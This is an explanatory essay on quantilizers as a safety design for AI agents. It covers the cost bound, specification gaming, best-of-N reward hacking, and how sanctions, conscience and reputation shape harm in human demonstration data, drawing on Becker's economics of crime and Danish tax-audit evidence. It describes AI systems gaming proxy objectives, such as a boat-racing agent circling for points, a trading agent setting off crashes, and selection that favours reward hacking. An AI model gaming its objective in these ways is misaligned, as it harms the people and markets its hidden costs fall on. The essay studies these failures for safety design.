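# Sanctions, conscience and reputation as filters that keep harm out of human demonstration data

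## Quantilizers and the costs their objective leaves out

A quantilizer is an AI agent that picks at random among the better-scoring actions a person might plausibly take, instead of searching for the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. People who build an AI system can rarely write down everything they care about, and a system that optimizes hard for an incomplete objective can damage the things it leaves out. Taylor's remedy relies on the fact that people seldom do catastrophic things, so an agent that stays close to what people do should seldom do them either.

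How far that reasoning holds depends on why people behave as they do. Many harmful acts would benefit the person who commits them, but people pass them up because they fear prosecution, would feel guilty, or would lose the trust of those they deal with. The agent's objective may include none of these reasons. Human behaviour may therefore show less harm than someone with no conscience and nothing to fear would do given the same opportunities. A quantilizer selects from the high-scoring actions, where the temptation to do harm is greatest.

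### The incomplete objective

The proxy utility, written U, is the stated objective an AI system uses to rank actions. It stands in for what the designers want and may omit things they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives her example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. Its proxy utility gives the same score to a profit made by picking undervalued shares and an equal profit made by betting on a fall and then setting off a panic. If setting off a panic would earn one dollar more, an agent that maximises U would do it.

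Milder versions of this failure are common in practice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, because circling scored more points than finishing the race. Other programs, meant to evolve fast walkers, produced creatures with very long legs that fell over. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring high on the stated objective while producing a result the designer considers poor.

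*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues formally that greater ability makes the problem worse. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers can supply an astronomical number of bits of information about what they want. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. If the designers constrain the agent enough, even a modestly informative proxy can raise performance above its present level. The proxy is therefore useful if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. In a quantilizer, a distribution of ordinary actions provides that limit.

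### How a quantilizer chooses

That distribution, called the base distribution, assigns a probability to each possible action. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For the stock-market agent, the base distribution might come from the plans professional traders carry out, with common plans getting high probability and strange ones very little.

The agent then ranks all these actions by proxy utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a fraction q of the total probability. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to the base distribution. This is a q-quantilizer. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of human behaviour as ranked by the proxy. At q = 1, it keeps every action and so imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, but it can still choose only actions that have some probability under the base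 distribution.

MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, and gives the example of an agent with the goal of reducing cancer rates. The agent might find that the rate falls if more people die of something else first, a plan that could score very well on a careless proxy. But human doctors and researchers almost never act on such a plan, so it has almost no weight in the base distribution and the agent is unlikely to draw it. The same reasoning covers a subtler worry, that an agent content with "good enough" might build a ruthless maximiser to do the job for it. A quantilizer will hardly ever do this if people hardly ever do so.

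The choice of q trades safety against usefulness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a broad 2025 survey of safety methods, objects that such conservative optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and does not expect the benefit to justify this restriction. The objection leaves open whether the safety benefit is real, which depends on the guarantee itself.

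### The cost bound

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the hidden harm it does, meaning harm that the proxy utility does not count. Suppose that c(a) is never below zero. Then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a,

and so Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The first line follows from how the agent chooses. The surviving actions had a total probability of q, and the agent scales them up to total 1, which multiplies each probability by 1/q. Discarded actions drop to zero. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its weight, so it ends up with less than 1/q times its original probability. The second line follows from multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions. The result, called the cost bound, is that the expected harm of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times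 the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose that one in every thousand trading plans people carry out sets off a crash, that a crash does $1 billion of damage, and that all other plans are harmless. Copying a trader at random then has an expected cost of $1 million. A 0.1-quantilizer's chance of setting off a crash is at most one in a hundred, so its expected cost is at most $10 million. It reaches that maximum if every crash-causing plan ranks in the top tenth by profit. If such plans are no more profitable than others, the chance of a crash stays at one in a thousand, and if they all lose money, it falls to zero. Within this limit, the expected cost depends on the top harm share, which is the fraction of harmful actions among those in the top fraction q by proxy utility.

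The bound is attractive because designers do not have to identify the harmful plans, or even say what kind of harm worries them. No other design can get more proxy utility while guaranteeing the same bound. If an agent gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, it would break the bound if all the hidden harm lay in that action. To satisfy the bound for every possible pattern of harm, an agent must therefore cap each action's probability at D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under that cap by giving the actions with the highest proxy utility their maximum probability first.

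Repetition can weaken this protection. If the trading agent quantilizes each of two orders separately with q = 0.1, each order can become ten times as likely, and a particular pair of orders a hundred times as likely. If the harm of a sequence is just the sum of the harms of its steps, the factor for expected harm stays at ten. If the harm comes from the combination, as when individually harmless orders add up to market manipulation, the protection weakens with every step. The designers can restore it by treating a whole day's trading as one action, but they then need a base distribution over whole days of human trading, which is much harder to learn.

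The other condition is that hidden harm is never negative, so hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms in the average. If half of all plans do $100 of unseen damage and the other half do $100 of unseen good, the average is zero, and a naive use of the bound would give zero expected damage at any q. Yet if the damaging half is also the more profitable half, a 0.5-quantilizer does $100 of damage every time. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits have a known ceiling, but the bound gains an extra term that grows with the ceiling. In this example, the extended formula gives exactly $100. Carey also proves that when the hidden part has no ceiling and no floor, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

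The assumption is reasonable enough for fraud, pollution or a market crash. One can count harm as the amount by which an action leaves the world worse than doing nothing would have, or as zero if it doesn't leave the world worse. The bound then limits the damage an agent does, but it no longer covers unseen good that people do and the agent might fail to do.

### What the demonstrators have to show

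A factor of ten is tolerable if the base distribution is very safe and ruinous otherwise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one in it, where the pick is very likely fine. It then asks where such "trusted" distributions would come from and how anyone could estimate the expected error in them. It also warns that performance seems to improve as one turns up the risk setting, until a possibly sudden failure.

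Carey answers the question of trust with a condition on the demonstrations, the examples of human conduct the agent learns from. An action's true value has an explicit part, the proxy utility, and an implicit part, everything the designers left out. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the implicit part, averaged over the base distribution, is no worse than −k. If hidden harm is never negative, this means the demonstrators do at most k of it on average, and the cost bound becomes k/q. In the trading example, k is $1 million and the bound is $10 million.

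The idea behind the condition is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the teacher's own conduct shows it. A driving instructor who never mentions pedestrians can still teach a pupil to stop for them by always stopping. If the instructor neither mentions pedestrians nor stops for them, the pupil has no way to find out that they matter, whatever learning algorithm is used.

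This requirement is sensible but weaker than it may look, because it concerns only the average harm in what demonstrators do, not their reasons. One trader has never thought of crashing the market, another has thought of it and considers it wrong, and a third would do it if it didn't carry a prison sentence. All three look the same in the data. The difference hardly matters for a system that copies conduct under the conditions in which people produced it. It does matter for predicting how the conduct would change if those conditions changed, or how much harm the high-profit end of the distribution would contain without them.

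### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied a closely related problem for decades. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function with an employment contract. An ideal contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

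Their explanation of why contracts nevertheless work tolerably well uses an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The reward function does not include vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box, under a contract that also leaves out vases, would walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, be fired and get a bad reputation, or feel ashamed of her clumsiness. Law and social norms add a term to the contract that neither party wrote down.

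Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out such unwritten terms for themselves, by predicting what a community would condemn. A quantilizer doesn't need to make that prediction. Given enough records of people carrying boxes, it will mostly walk round vases because people mostly do, without having to work out what a vase is worth or why anyone minds. The drawback is that the right answer varies with the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need at once, nobody cares about the vase, but if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may care a great deal. Records from an ordinary warehouse are a poor guide to either case.

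The few workers who did go straight through carried more boxes per hour than the rest, so a quantilizer that ranks by boxes per hour will place them near the top.

The penalties that kept their colleagues on the longer path are examples of filters, which are penalties or restraints that make people less likely to take a harmful action. Legal penalties are fines, damages, prison and whatever else a court or regulator can impose. Conscience is the restraint people place on themselves out of guilt, shame or the conviction that an act is wrong, and it can operate even when nobody is watching. Reputation restrains people because others may refuse to hire, trade with or befriend someone they know has behaved badly. All three often discourage the same act, and their effects are hard to distinguish in the data.

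### Available, performed and recorded actions

With filters, "what humans do" can mean three different sets of actions. Available actions are what people would do for the same gains if no filter held them back. They exclude plans that occur to nobody, since those would go undone with or without a law against them. Performed actions are what people do with the filters in force. Recorded actions are the performed actions that reach the data, as the data describe them. A trader who manipulates a price and hides it well has performed a harmful action, but the record may show an ordinary sale or nothing.

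In the trader example, again with invented figures, 50 plans in every thousand would involve manipulation without any filter, and 10 do with the filters in force. An auditor who goes through the records can recognise 4 of those 10. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the cost bound multiplies each rate by ten, which gives ceilings of 50, 10 and 4 per cent on the chance that the agent manipulates the market.

Each figure is correct for its own distribution, but the mathematics does not determine which one to use. An agent that samples faithfully from what traders do has a ceiling of 10 per cent, however tempting manipulation would be without courts. That lower figure is misleading if the agent can draw manipulative plans that the auditor has mistaken for honest ones. The higher figure becomes relevant if the agent's behaviour drifts from what people do under restraint towards what they would do without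 it. The claim that human data understate the harm among the highest-scoring actions is therefore incomplete without a baseline, which could be either what people do or what they would do for the same gains if nothing held them back.

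## How a filter changes the harm found among top-scoring actions

Two filters can stop the same number of harmful acts but leave very different behaviour in the data. One may stop petty theft and miss large frauds, while another does the reverse. A quantilizer draws only from actions that score high on its proxy utility, so the harm it does depends on how many harmful acts the filter misses among those actions.

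### The pass rate

Consider all the available actions that offer one particular gain, and let h be the fraction of them that are harmful. The pass rate, w, is the fraction of those harmful actions that people perform despite the filter. The model assumes that the filter never discourages harmless actions. It also assumes that people who hold back from a harmful action do something ordinary instead, which does no harm and brings no special gain. For every 100 available actions at that gain, people then perform 100wh harmful ones and 100(1 − h) harmless ones. The harmful share of performed actions at that gain is therefore

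wh / (wh + 1 − h).

The filter multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless actions by w. Suppose h is 40 per cent, so there are two harmful actions for every three harmless ones, and w is 0.1, so one harmful action in ten gets through. The ratio falls from 2:3 to 0.2:3, which means that one in sixteen of the remaining actions, or 6.25 per cent, is harmful.

The same pass rate protects much less where harmless actions are scarce. If 1 per cent of available actions are harmful, a filter that stops nine in ten harmful actions cuts their share to about 0.1 per cent. If 90 per cent are harmful, the same filter leaves 47 per cent. If all of them are harmful, everything people still do at that gain is harmful, even if few people do it, because they have no honest way to earn the same gain.

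The assumption about what people do instead has a smaller effect. If everyone who held back found a harmless route to the same gain, the harmful share would be wh, or 4 per cent instead of 6.25 per cent in the example with two harmful actions for every three harmless ones.

### Weighing a gain against a penalty

The pass rate follows from how people decide. Suppose that someone could gain an amount g by a harmful act and expects it to cost them C. This expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the sanction, plus whatever guilt or loss of trust the person foresees, in the same units as the gain. The person goes ahead if g is greater than C. Since people differ in what they expect, the pass rate at gain g is the fraction of people whose expected penalty is smaller than g:

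w(g) = P(C(g) < g).

Few people do this calculation explicitly. Some would never consider the act, and the model can represent them with a very large C. The filter's effect on a quantilizer depends on how the expected penalty changes as the gain grows, and three simple patterns cover the main possibilities.

Under a flat filter, the penalty is the same whatever the gain. If the fine is 73 and everyone expects an even chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 36.5. People then pass up every harmful act that would gain them 36 or less and commit every one that would gain them 37 or more.

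Under a proportional filter, the penalty rises in proportion to the gain. Suppose that offenders must pay four times what they gained. Nine people in ten think they have an even chance of getting caught, so they expect a penalty of twice the gain and hold back. The remaining tenth put the chance at one in ten, so they expect a penalty of only 40 per cent of the gain and go ahead. The pass rate is one in ten whether the gain is small or large.

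Under a rising filter, the penalty grows faster than the gain, so people commit small offences but not large ones. For example, large gains might attract attention, so that the chance of getting caught is the gain divided by 45, while the fine is ten times the gain. An offence that gains 4 is then worth the risk, because the expected penalty is about 3.6, but one that gains 5 has an expected penalty of about 5.6.

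### One thousand choices

An invented example compares the three filters. Of 1,000 actions open to people, 900 are ordinary, with a gain of 0 and no harm. Of the other 100, 60 are harmless and 40 do one unit of harm each. The gains from these 100 actions are spread evenly from 1 to 40, so each gain has one harmful action and an average of 1.5 harmless ones. The proxy utility includes the gain but not the harm.

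Each filter stops 36 of the 40 harmful acts, and the people it stops do something ordinary instead. Four harmful acts remain among 1,000, so the average harm rate is 0.4 per cent with every filter. Counting the harmful acts in the whole record would therefore not distinguish one filter from another.

A quantilizer with q = 1% draws from the ten highest-scoring actions. With no filter or with the flat filter, these are the actions with gains of 37 to 40, four harmful and six harmless, so the top harm share is 40 per cent. Under the proportional filter, one harmful action in ten survives at every gain, and the share is 6.25 per cent. Under the rising filter, the four surviving harmful actions have gains of 1 to 4, so none of them is in the top ten and the share is zero.

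The differences depend on how strongly the quantilizer selects. The table shows the top harm share for several values of q, along with the upper limit that the cost bound sets for performed actions.

| Fraction sampled (q) | No filter (available actions) | Flat filter | Proportional filter | Rising filter | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 8% | 6.25% | 0% | 8% |
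| 2% | 40% | 20% | 6.25% | 0% | 20% |
| 1% | 40% | 40% | 6.25% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 40% | 6.25% | 0% | 80% |

At q = 10%, all three filters give the same result, because the top 100 actions include every harmful act that anyone still commits. A designer who tested the agent at that setting and found 4 per cent harm could not tell whether the figure at 1 per cent would be zero or 40. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar difficulty in systems that opponents try to exploit, where the failure is hard to observe while optimisation is weak, but here the difficulty arises without an opponent.

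In practice, people rarely all expect the same penalty. Suppose the penalty is unrelated to the gain and people's expectations of it are spread evenly from 0 to 205. The filter again stops 36 of the 40 harmful acts. The pass rate rises steadily with the gain, from about 0.5 per cent at a gain of 1 to nearly 20 per cent at a gain of 40, and the top harm share at q = 1% is about 11 per cent. That is well below the 40 per cent under a flat penalty that everyone expects, but almost twice the share under the proportional filter. Whenever people's expected penalties are unrelated to the gain, a larger gain outweighs at least as many of them, so the pass rate never falls as the gain rises.

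The example also assumes that the proxy utility measures exactly what tempts people. That is nearly true for a trader whose bonus depends on profit and an agent that ranks trades by profit. It is less true for an inspector who fakes a safety check to go home early, since the inspector gains an afternoon off and the company's profit may hardly change. The flat filter is dangerous to the extent that the proxy measures what tempted the offenders. If the proxy were unrelated to what people gain from misconduct, the top harm share would be 0.4 per cent under every filter.

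### What the average does and does not reveal

With 0.4 per cent harm overall and q = 1%, the cost bound limits the harmful share of top-scoring actions to 40 per cent. This limit holds under all three filters, but only the flat filter reaches it, because only the largest gains are worth risking a flat penalty. The same average harm can therefore occur with very different shares of harm among the top-scoring actions.

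Mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure, has reached the same conclusion in more general terms. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy. What happens to the goal as the measure grows depends heavily on how these two parts vary together. In one of the paper's cases, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small, and optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster in this case when extreme discrepancies are rarer. In the 1,000 choices, the discrepancy is the hidden harm. Every filter leaves the same amount of it, and the filters differ only in the gains that go with it.

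*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate several candidate outputs, discard those that fail a learned safety check, and choose among the rest by a learned score. Its analysis relies on how often the underlying model produces each class of outputs and how high the scores are within that class. A rate of four harmful acts in 1,000 is an example of the first quantity. The range of those acts' gains, such as 1 to 4 or 37 to 40, is an example of the second, which the average harm rate does not reflect.

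A falling offence rate can therefore be misleading, because the top harm share may not fall with it. Suppose a regulator raises a flat expected penalty from 20.5 to 36.5. The number of harmful acts drops from 20 to 4, and the average harm rate drops from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The top harm share at q = 1% stays at 40 per cent, because every act the new penalty stops had a gain of 36 or less. Raising the penalty to 38.5 leaves two harmful acts and halves the top harm share to 20 per cent, and a penalty above 40 stops all the harmful acts.

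In this example, human data understate harm on average under all three filters, since 4 per cent of available actions are harmful but only 0.4 per cent of performed actions are. Among the top-scoring 1 per cent of actions, 40 per cent would be harmful without a filter. The data understate this share under the proportional filter, where they show 6.25 per cent, and under the rising filter, where they show none, but not under the flat filter, where they show the full 40 per cent.

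An exact quantilizer keeps the filter's protection, so an understatement of this kind does not by itself make it dangerous. The quantilizer does no harm under the rising filter, where the record differs most from the unrestrained world, and the most harm under the flat filter, where the top of the record matches that world. The danger arises if the agent acts on a learned model of human behaviour that has lost the filter's effect.

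These comparisons assume that some harmless actions have large gains. If the 60 harmless opportunities were ordinary choices with no gain, the four remaining harmful acts would rank first under every filter, and six ordinary choices would fill the rest of the top ten. The top harm share would then be 40 per cent under every filter, including the rising one. A filter that leaves only petty offences protects a quantilizer if many harmless actions score higher than those offences.

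### When the proxy and the true value part company

A long-standing worry about quantilizers is that the very highest-scoring actions may be the most harmful. For ordinary actions, a decent proxy agrees fairly well with the true value. As an agent pushes the proxy higher, small differences between them can grow until the hidden harm outweighs everything else. Suppose that most actions are mediocre and do little harm, a smaller number score well with little hidden harm, and a very few score highest but do enormous hidden harm. A quantilizer with a large q mostly picks mediocre actions, while one with a very small q picks only disastrous ones. It does well if q falls in between, but the proxy utility alone can't be used to find that range. If every high-scoring action does a lot of hidden harm, no choice of q helps, because the proxy itself is bad.

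How quickly the measure and the goal diverge depends on how common extreme discrepancies between them are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. When it follows a power law, in which they are much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. The paper derives a rough limit on how selective one can be before further selection may backfire. With a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal, the limit is about the top 49 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

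The flat filter produces the pattern that the worry describes, since every harmful action has a gain above 36. To compare gains and harms, suppose that each harmful act destroys 40 units of value, as much as the largest gain. The average true value of the quantilizer's choice is then about 12 at q = 10%, 23 at 5%, and 28 at 2%, but it drops to 22.5 at 1%. The worry is mistaken about the other two filters, under which the average keeps rising as q shrinks. At q = 1%, it reaches about 35 under the proportional filter and 37 under the rising one.

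Under the flat filter, the correlation between gain and true value across all 1,000 choices is about 0.91. At that correlation, the limit from *On Goodhart's law* would be roughly the top 45 per cent, but the quantilizer does best at about 2 per cent. The limit is stricter because it allows for discrepancies that can grow very large, whereas here no act destroys more than 40. A correlation measured over ordinary behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the best q without also knowing how bad the worst acts can get.

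The pattern changes again if the harms can be much larger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection on a proxy becomes stronger: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. All four occur in the 1,000 choices. With harms of 40 units, the average true value improves steadily under the proportional and rising filters, but improves and then declines under the flat filter. With harms of 1,000 units, the average under the flat filter falls from about −3 at q = 100% to −26 at 10% and −362 at 1%.

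The rising filter with harms of 1,000 units gives the most surprising result. The average true value falls from about −3 with pure imitation to −28 at q = 10%, because moderate selection picks out people's small, profitable offences along with their honest successes. At q = 5% it rises to +24, because the offences no longer score high enough to be selected. A designer who became more selective step by step and stopped as soon as the average fell would not reach this improvement.

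### Evidence from systems that select by score

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* deals mainly with best-of-N, a method closely related to quantilization in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. No candidate can become more than N times as likely as it was originally, so the cost bound applies with N in place of 1/q. Applied to the 1,000 choices with N = 100, best-of-N picks a harmful act about 25 per cent of the time under the flat filter, 6 per cent under the proportional filter and 0.1 per cent under the rising filter. Under the flat filter, it picks a harmful act less often than a quantilizer with q = 1% does, because 100 random draws contain none of the top ten actions more than a third of the time.

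Best-of-N selection has been a practical problem for robots. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As N grows, the selected candidate is more likely to have a predicted score that is too high. The paper also tests a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Softer selection raised this by about 8 to 9 points at some settings, but most of the improvement disappeared when the rule became very soft. As with a quantilizer, selecting too little can worsen results, as can selecting too much.

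The robot's scores, however, go wrong for a different reason from those in the filter model. The robot's scores are estimates, and the highest tend to be those with the largest upward errors. In the 1,000 choices, the scores measure the gain perfectly. Harmful acts score highest under the flat filter because people committed them only when the gain was large enough to outweigh the risk. Measuring the gain more accurately would not help, and might make matters worse by placing those acts at the top more reliably.

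The most direct evidence on quantilizers trained on human demonstrations comes from Carey, who compared them with plain imitation in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor proxy. A car meant to climb a hill earned reward for moving right, and a one-legged hopping robot earned it for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, which did not include a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earned points indefinitely.

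In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that simply maximised the proxy. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part of the reward could not be positive, so it was the only one for which the theory offered a quantilizer any guarantee.

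The results fit the idea that top-scoring human actions can be better or worse than average ones, depending on the task. But they are weak evidence about filters, because the players faced no legal sanctions for actions such as leaning too far forward. The quantilizers also had only a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts to learn from. Carey points out that the quantilizers only approximated their target distribution, so some of their poor results may reflect errors in learning.

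### Cutting off the very top

If the worst actions have the very highest scores, an obvious remedy is to exclude them. In the LessWrong forum post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asks why a quantilizer should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

In the 1,000 choices, sampling from the whole top tenth under the flat filter gives 4 per cent harm and an average gain of 13.8. The remedy, leaving out the top 1 per cent, removes all the harm and lowers the average gain to 11.1. Under the proportional filter, it reduces harm only from 4 per cent to 3.75. Under the rising filter, it raises harm slightly, to 4.4 per cent, because the agent gives up ten harmless actions and keeps all the petty offences.

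According to one reply to Altair, the standard design keeps the top-scoring actions because this gives the best guarantee when nothing is known about where the harm lies. In the example, the guaranteed ceiling on harm is 4 per cent for the whole top tenth and 4.4 per cent for the trimmed version. This small increase is acceptable if there is good reason to suspect a flat filter. According to another reply, trimming is acceptable for tasks such as stacking blocks, but an AI meant to cure cancer needs to do things people rarely do, and trimming removes those actions.

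If designers knew exactly how the proxy and the true value were related, they would not need to choose at random. They could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. According to the discussion, however, the best percentile can be very sensitive to small errors in that knowledge. Under the flat filter, for example, if the expected penalty is 36.5, an action with a gain of 36 is certain to be harmless and nearly as profitable as any other. If the expected penalty is actually 35.5, 40 per cent of the actions with that gain are harmful.

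## Legal penalties: which harmful acts they stop and which they leave

Whether the most profitable offences remain in human data depends on how the expected penalty grows with the gain. Legislators and courts partly determine this by setting fines and sentences, and police and auditors determine the rest by choosing where to look. Many common penalties, even some that seem to grow with the size of the crime, leave the largest offences worth committing.

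### Offending as a choice

The standard economic account of crime comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. It covers parking and tax offences as well as robbery and murder, and it assumes that offenders have much the same motives as everyone else. People commit an offence if it promises them more than they could get by spending the same time and effort on something else. Suppose that an offence brings a gain g, that the chance of conviction is p, and that the punishment is worth f in money. The offence is then worth

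p × V(g − f) + (1 − p) × V(g),

where V(x) is how much the person values ending up with x. If every extra unit matters equally, this reduces to g − pf, the gain minus the legal part of the expected penalty. The earlier fine of 73 with an even chance of conviction then costs as much on average as a fine of 3,650 with a chance of one in a hundred.

Becker points out that rare, harsh punishment is the cheaper policy, because it needs fewer police officers, judges and juries. It also makes people's expected losses vary more. If the fine is 73, nobody can expect to lose more than 73. If it is 3,650, someone who puts the chance of conviction at one in ten expects to lose 365, while someone who puts it at one in a thousand expects to lose less than 4. The offences that still occur are therefore less concentrated among those with the largest gains.

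In this account, a fine is the price of an offence. Becker accepts the comparison and mentions a newspaper cartoon in which a sign on a police car lists a speed limit of 30, a $5 fine for every mile over it, and an invitation to drivers to pick a speed they can afford. He extends the comparison to prison, so that the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail.

Becker also argues that the fine should depend on the harm. If the expected fine equals the harm, people commit only the offences that benefit them more than they harm everyone else. For a given harm, this fine is a flat filter because it stays the same however much the offender gains. The filter is benign if the offender's gain counts as much as the victim's loss. In the 1,000 choices, the flat filter did damage because the expected penalty of 36.5 was less than the 40 units of value that each harmful act destroyed. Becker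 concedes that courts would make serious mistakes in measuring harm, and any fine they set too low fails to stop the offences with the largest gains.

### Penalties that grow with the gain

Legal penalties stop a larger share of harmful acts as the gains from those acts increase only if the penalties grow faster than the gains. Many penalties do increase with the gain, but too slowly to have this effect.

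Suppose a court takes back whatever the offender gained and does nothing else. The expected penalty is pg, which is always less than g unless conviction is certain. Someone with an even chance of conviction keeps half the profit on average, so every offence still pays. If the court adds a fixed fine F, the expected penalty becomes p(g + F), and the offence pays when

g > pF / (1 − p).

With a fine of 73 and a 50% chance of conviction, confiscation raises the gain at which an offence becomes worthwhile from 36.5 to 73. This stops more offences, but those that remain are still the ones with the largest gains.

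A penalty of several times the gain acts as a proportional filter. American antitrust plaintiffs, for example, can claim triple damages. If their loss roughly equals the offender's gain, g, and the offender's chance of losing in court is p, the expected penalty is about 3pg. This exceeds the gain when p is above one in three, so whatever the size of the offence, people who put their chance of losing above that level hold back and people who put it lower go ahead.

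Closer scrutiny of large sums can make the expected penalty rise with the gain, but scrutiny alone may not be enough to deter the act. If the fine is fixed and the chance of conviction grows in proportion to the gain, the expected penalty grows only in proportion to the gain, and it stops growing once conviction is certain.

The table compares several rules. The chance of conviction is one in two except in the last row.

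| Penalty | Offences that still pay | Type of filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 73 | Gains above 36.5 | Flat |
| Confiscation of the gain | All | None |
| Confiscation and a fine of 73 | Gains above 73 | Flat |
| Four times the gain | None, except for people who put the chance below one in four | Proportional |
| Four times the gain, up to a limit of 60 | Gains above 30 | Flat |
| Ten times the gain, with a chance of conviction equal to the gain divided by 45 | Gains below 4.5 | Rising |

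The fifth row matters most in practice because real penalties have limits. New York's 1965 statutes, which Becker cites, capped fines at $1,000 for the more serious class of misdemeanours and $500 for the less serious. If courts convict one offender in five, a $1,000 cap means an expected fine of at most $200, so any offence that gains more than that is profitable on average.

Offenders' ability to pay also limits what fines can deter. In one study that Becker mentions, about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines. If someone who owns 20 units has an even chance of conviction, a fine can take at most those 20 units and the gain from the offence. Any offence that gains more than 20 units is therefore profitable on average, whatever fine the statute prescribes.

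Becker proposes adding prison where the harm exceeds what offenders can pay. Prison sentences also have a maximum, so a kidnapper who already faces it risks no further punishment by killing the victim. Once gains are large enough, every legal penalty therefore stops increasing with them, unless courts catch all the largest offences and recover everything the offenders made.

Wealth can also lower the chance of conviction. Becker reasons that high earners lose more from a given prison term, so they have more reason to spend money on planning, good lawyers, appeals and bribes. Observers had often reported lower conviction rates among richer defendants for offences that carry prison. Where the largest gains go to people who can afford such defences, the lower chance of conviction counteracts the closer scrutiny that large sums attract.

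Becker finds that penalties rise with the seriousness of a crime. Across seven American felonies, conviction rates and average prison terms were higher for the more serious ones. Public spending on police and courts was almost $1,000 per murder, compared with an average of about $500 per reported felony. But seriousness here means harm to victims, while a quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility. A price-fixing agreement can earn a fortune without being reported to the police, whereas a murder may earn the killer nothing.

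### The chance of getting caught

Judges have long believed that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment," as Lord Shawness said in 1965 (quoted in Becker). In Becker's model, this holds only for offenders who like risk. They would rather face a one-in-four chance of losing 80 than a one-in-two chance of losing 40, although the average loss is 20 in both cases. For offenders who dislike risk, severity matters more.

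His evidence came from comparisons between American states. For the seven felonies, states with higher conviction rates or heavier punishments had fewer offences, and the conviction rate usually had the larger effect. These are correlations from the 1960s, and errors in counting offences could produce part of them. The conviction rate is the number of convictions divided by the number of offences, so a state that fails to record many of its crimes will seem to have both less crime and more certain punishment. This error exaggerates the effect of certainty in particular, so the comparison only weakly supports the judges' belief.

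A field experiment avoids that problem. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The following year, randomly chosen filers in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

Employers, banks and other third parties also report much of the income on a Danish tax return to the tax authority, so a false figure is easy to spot. Auditors found almost no evasion on this income, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reports, such as small-business profits. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

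The effect of the letters is the firmest of these results because recipients were chosen at random. The gap between the two kinds of income could partly reflect differences between employees and the self-employed. Auditors can also miss cash that left no trace, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

The experiment suggests that whether tax enforcement stops an offence depends more on the paper trail than on the amount. A large salary is as hard to hide as a small one. A quantilizer that ranked tax returns by income after tax would find few false salaries at the top, but it could find many understated business profits. The average evasion rate would be a poor guide to this risk, because third parties report most income, which keeps the average low.

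Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates, which make hiding income more profitable, increased evasion of tax on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with the effect on legal avoidance. If everyone had expected the same fixed penalty, evasion should have jumped once the gain exceeded it. The small increase fits a filter closer to the proportional kind, at least over the range of tax rates in Denmark.

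### Diplomats and parking tickets

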